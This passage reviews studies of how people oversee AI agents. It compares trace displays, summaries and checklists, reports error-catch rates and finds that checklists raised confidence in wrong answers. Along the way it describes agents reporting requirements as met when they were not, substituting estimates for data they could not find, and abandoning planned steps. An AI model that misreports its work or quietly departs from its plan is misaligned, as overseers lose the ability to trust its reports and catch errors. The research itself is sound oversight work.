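*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which reports interviews with software practitioners, notes that the reasoning shown to users may not be everything the model wrote. Only 670 of the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied had separate records of reasoning, with a median length of 40 characters. They suspect these records were condensed. The practitioner interviews also suggest that reasoning helps only when people can keep up with it. One participant felt that following an agent too closely turned the user into its maintainer.

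### Whether people catch the errors

Users have difficulty keeping up with an agent that works in a browser. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) describes a common layout that shows the agent's written plan on one side of the screen and its live actions on the other. Eight participants reported switching between the two, and they often missed actions. Users can also miss actions when the interface shows less. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), a participant who had not turned on previews of the agent's actions did not notice that it had added four croissants to a shopping cart.

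People can also review a run after it ends. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this kind of review, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The standard display combined the agent's plan, a description of each action, screenshots and summaries of groups of steps.

In the first study, participants ran tasks themselves. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one. Three participants noticed this, but none of them got the right answer.

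The second study tested three ways of summarising a finished run, with the full trace still available. The researchers prepared the summaries by hand.

| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 427 s |
| Short text linked to screenshots | 52% | 294 s |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 542 s |

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's steps looked reasonable. A flowchart can show that the agent visited the right website without showing that it misread the page. The checklist also listed the agent's assumptions, which people found useful, so the formats differed in content. Each format also came with different tasks, only two of which had wrong answers.

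The third study was better controlled. Twelve new participants judged finished tasks, half with the standard display and half with one that added a checklist linked to the trace. Accuracy was 73% with the standard display and 77% with the checklist. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the gain came entirely from accepting two more correct answers with the checklist.

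The checklist made people more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, with average confidence of 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 without it. People caught errors faster with the checklist, in 230 seconds instead of 271, but the confidence interval for this difference included zero.

One likely reason is that the researchers based the checklist on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green tick even when the agent wrongly reported meeting it. A checklist based on tool results might work better, though the study didn't test one. Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the displays.

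A better display can help people find information that they already know to look for. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered questions about an agent's research runs, such as how it had spent its time and what files it had produced. They were right 93% of the time with the new interface and 80% with a standard dashboard (p = 0.031). Finding an unexpected error is harder, because people don't know what to look for. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) criticizes raw traces because they list events in order but don't connect them to what the user asked for.

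People can also supervise an agent before it starts. Developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) described revising plans with their agents to avoid likely mistakes. A plan is short enough to read in full but can't show how the agent will carry it out. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents abandoned, on average, 28% of the planned steps in sessions with an identifiable plan.

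In the largest of these experiments on catching errors, *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the visible checks in two, and passed those checks but contained a hidden defect in the other two. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functions. They could read the code, run it and question the agent.

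Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. The study didn't compare explanation formats, but it shows that people often fail to fix a defect even when they have access to all the necessary information. "Checks passed" is a very short summary, and many people seem to have relied on it despite the warning.

Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average when they resolved a hidden defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of hidden defects and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no clear difference. Seeing a visible failure may have made people more alert for a while. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak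 evidence of how quickly the effect fades.
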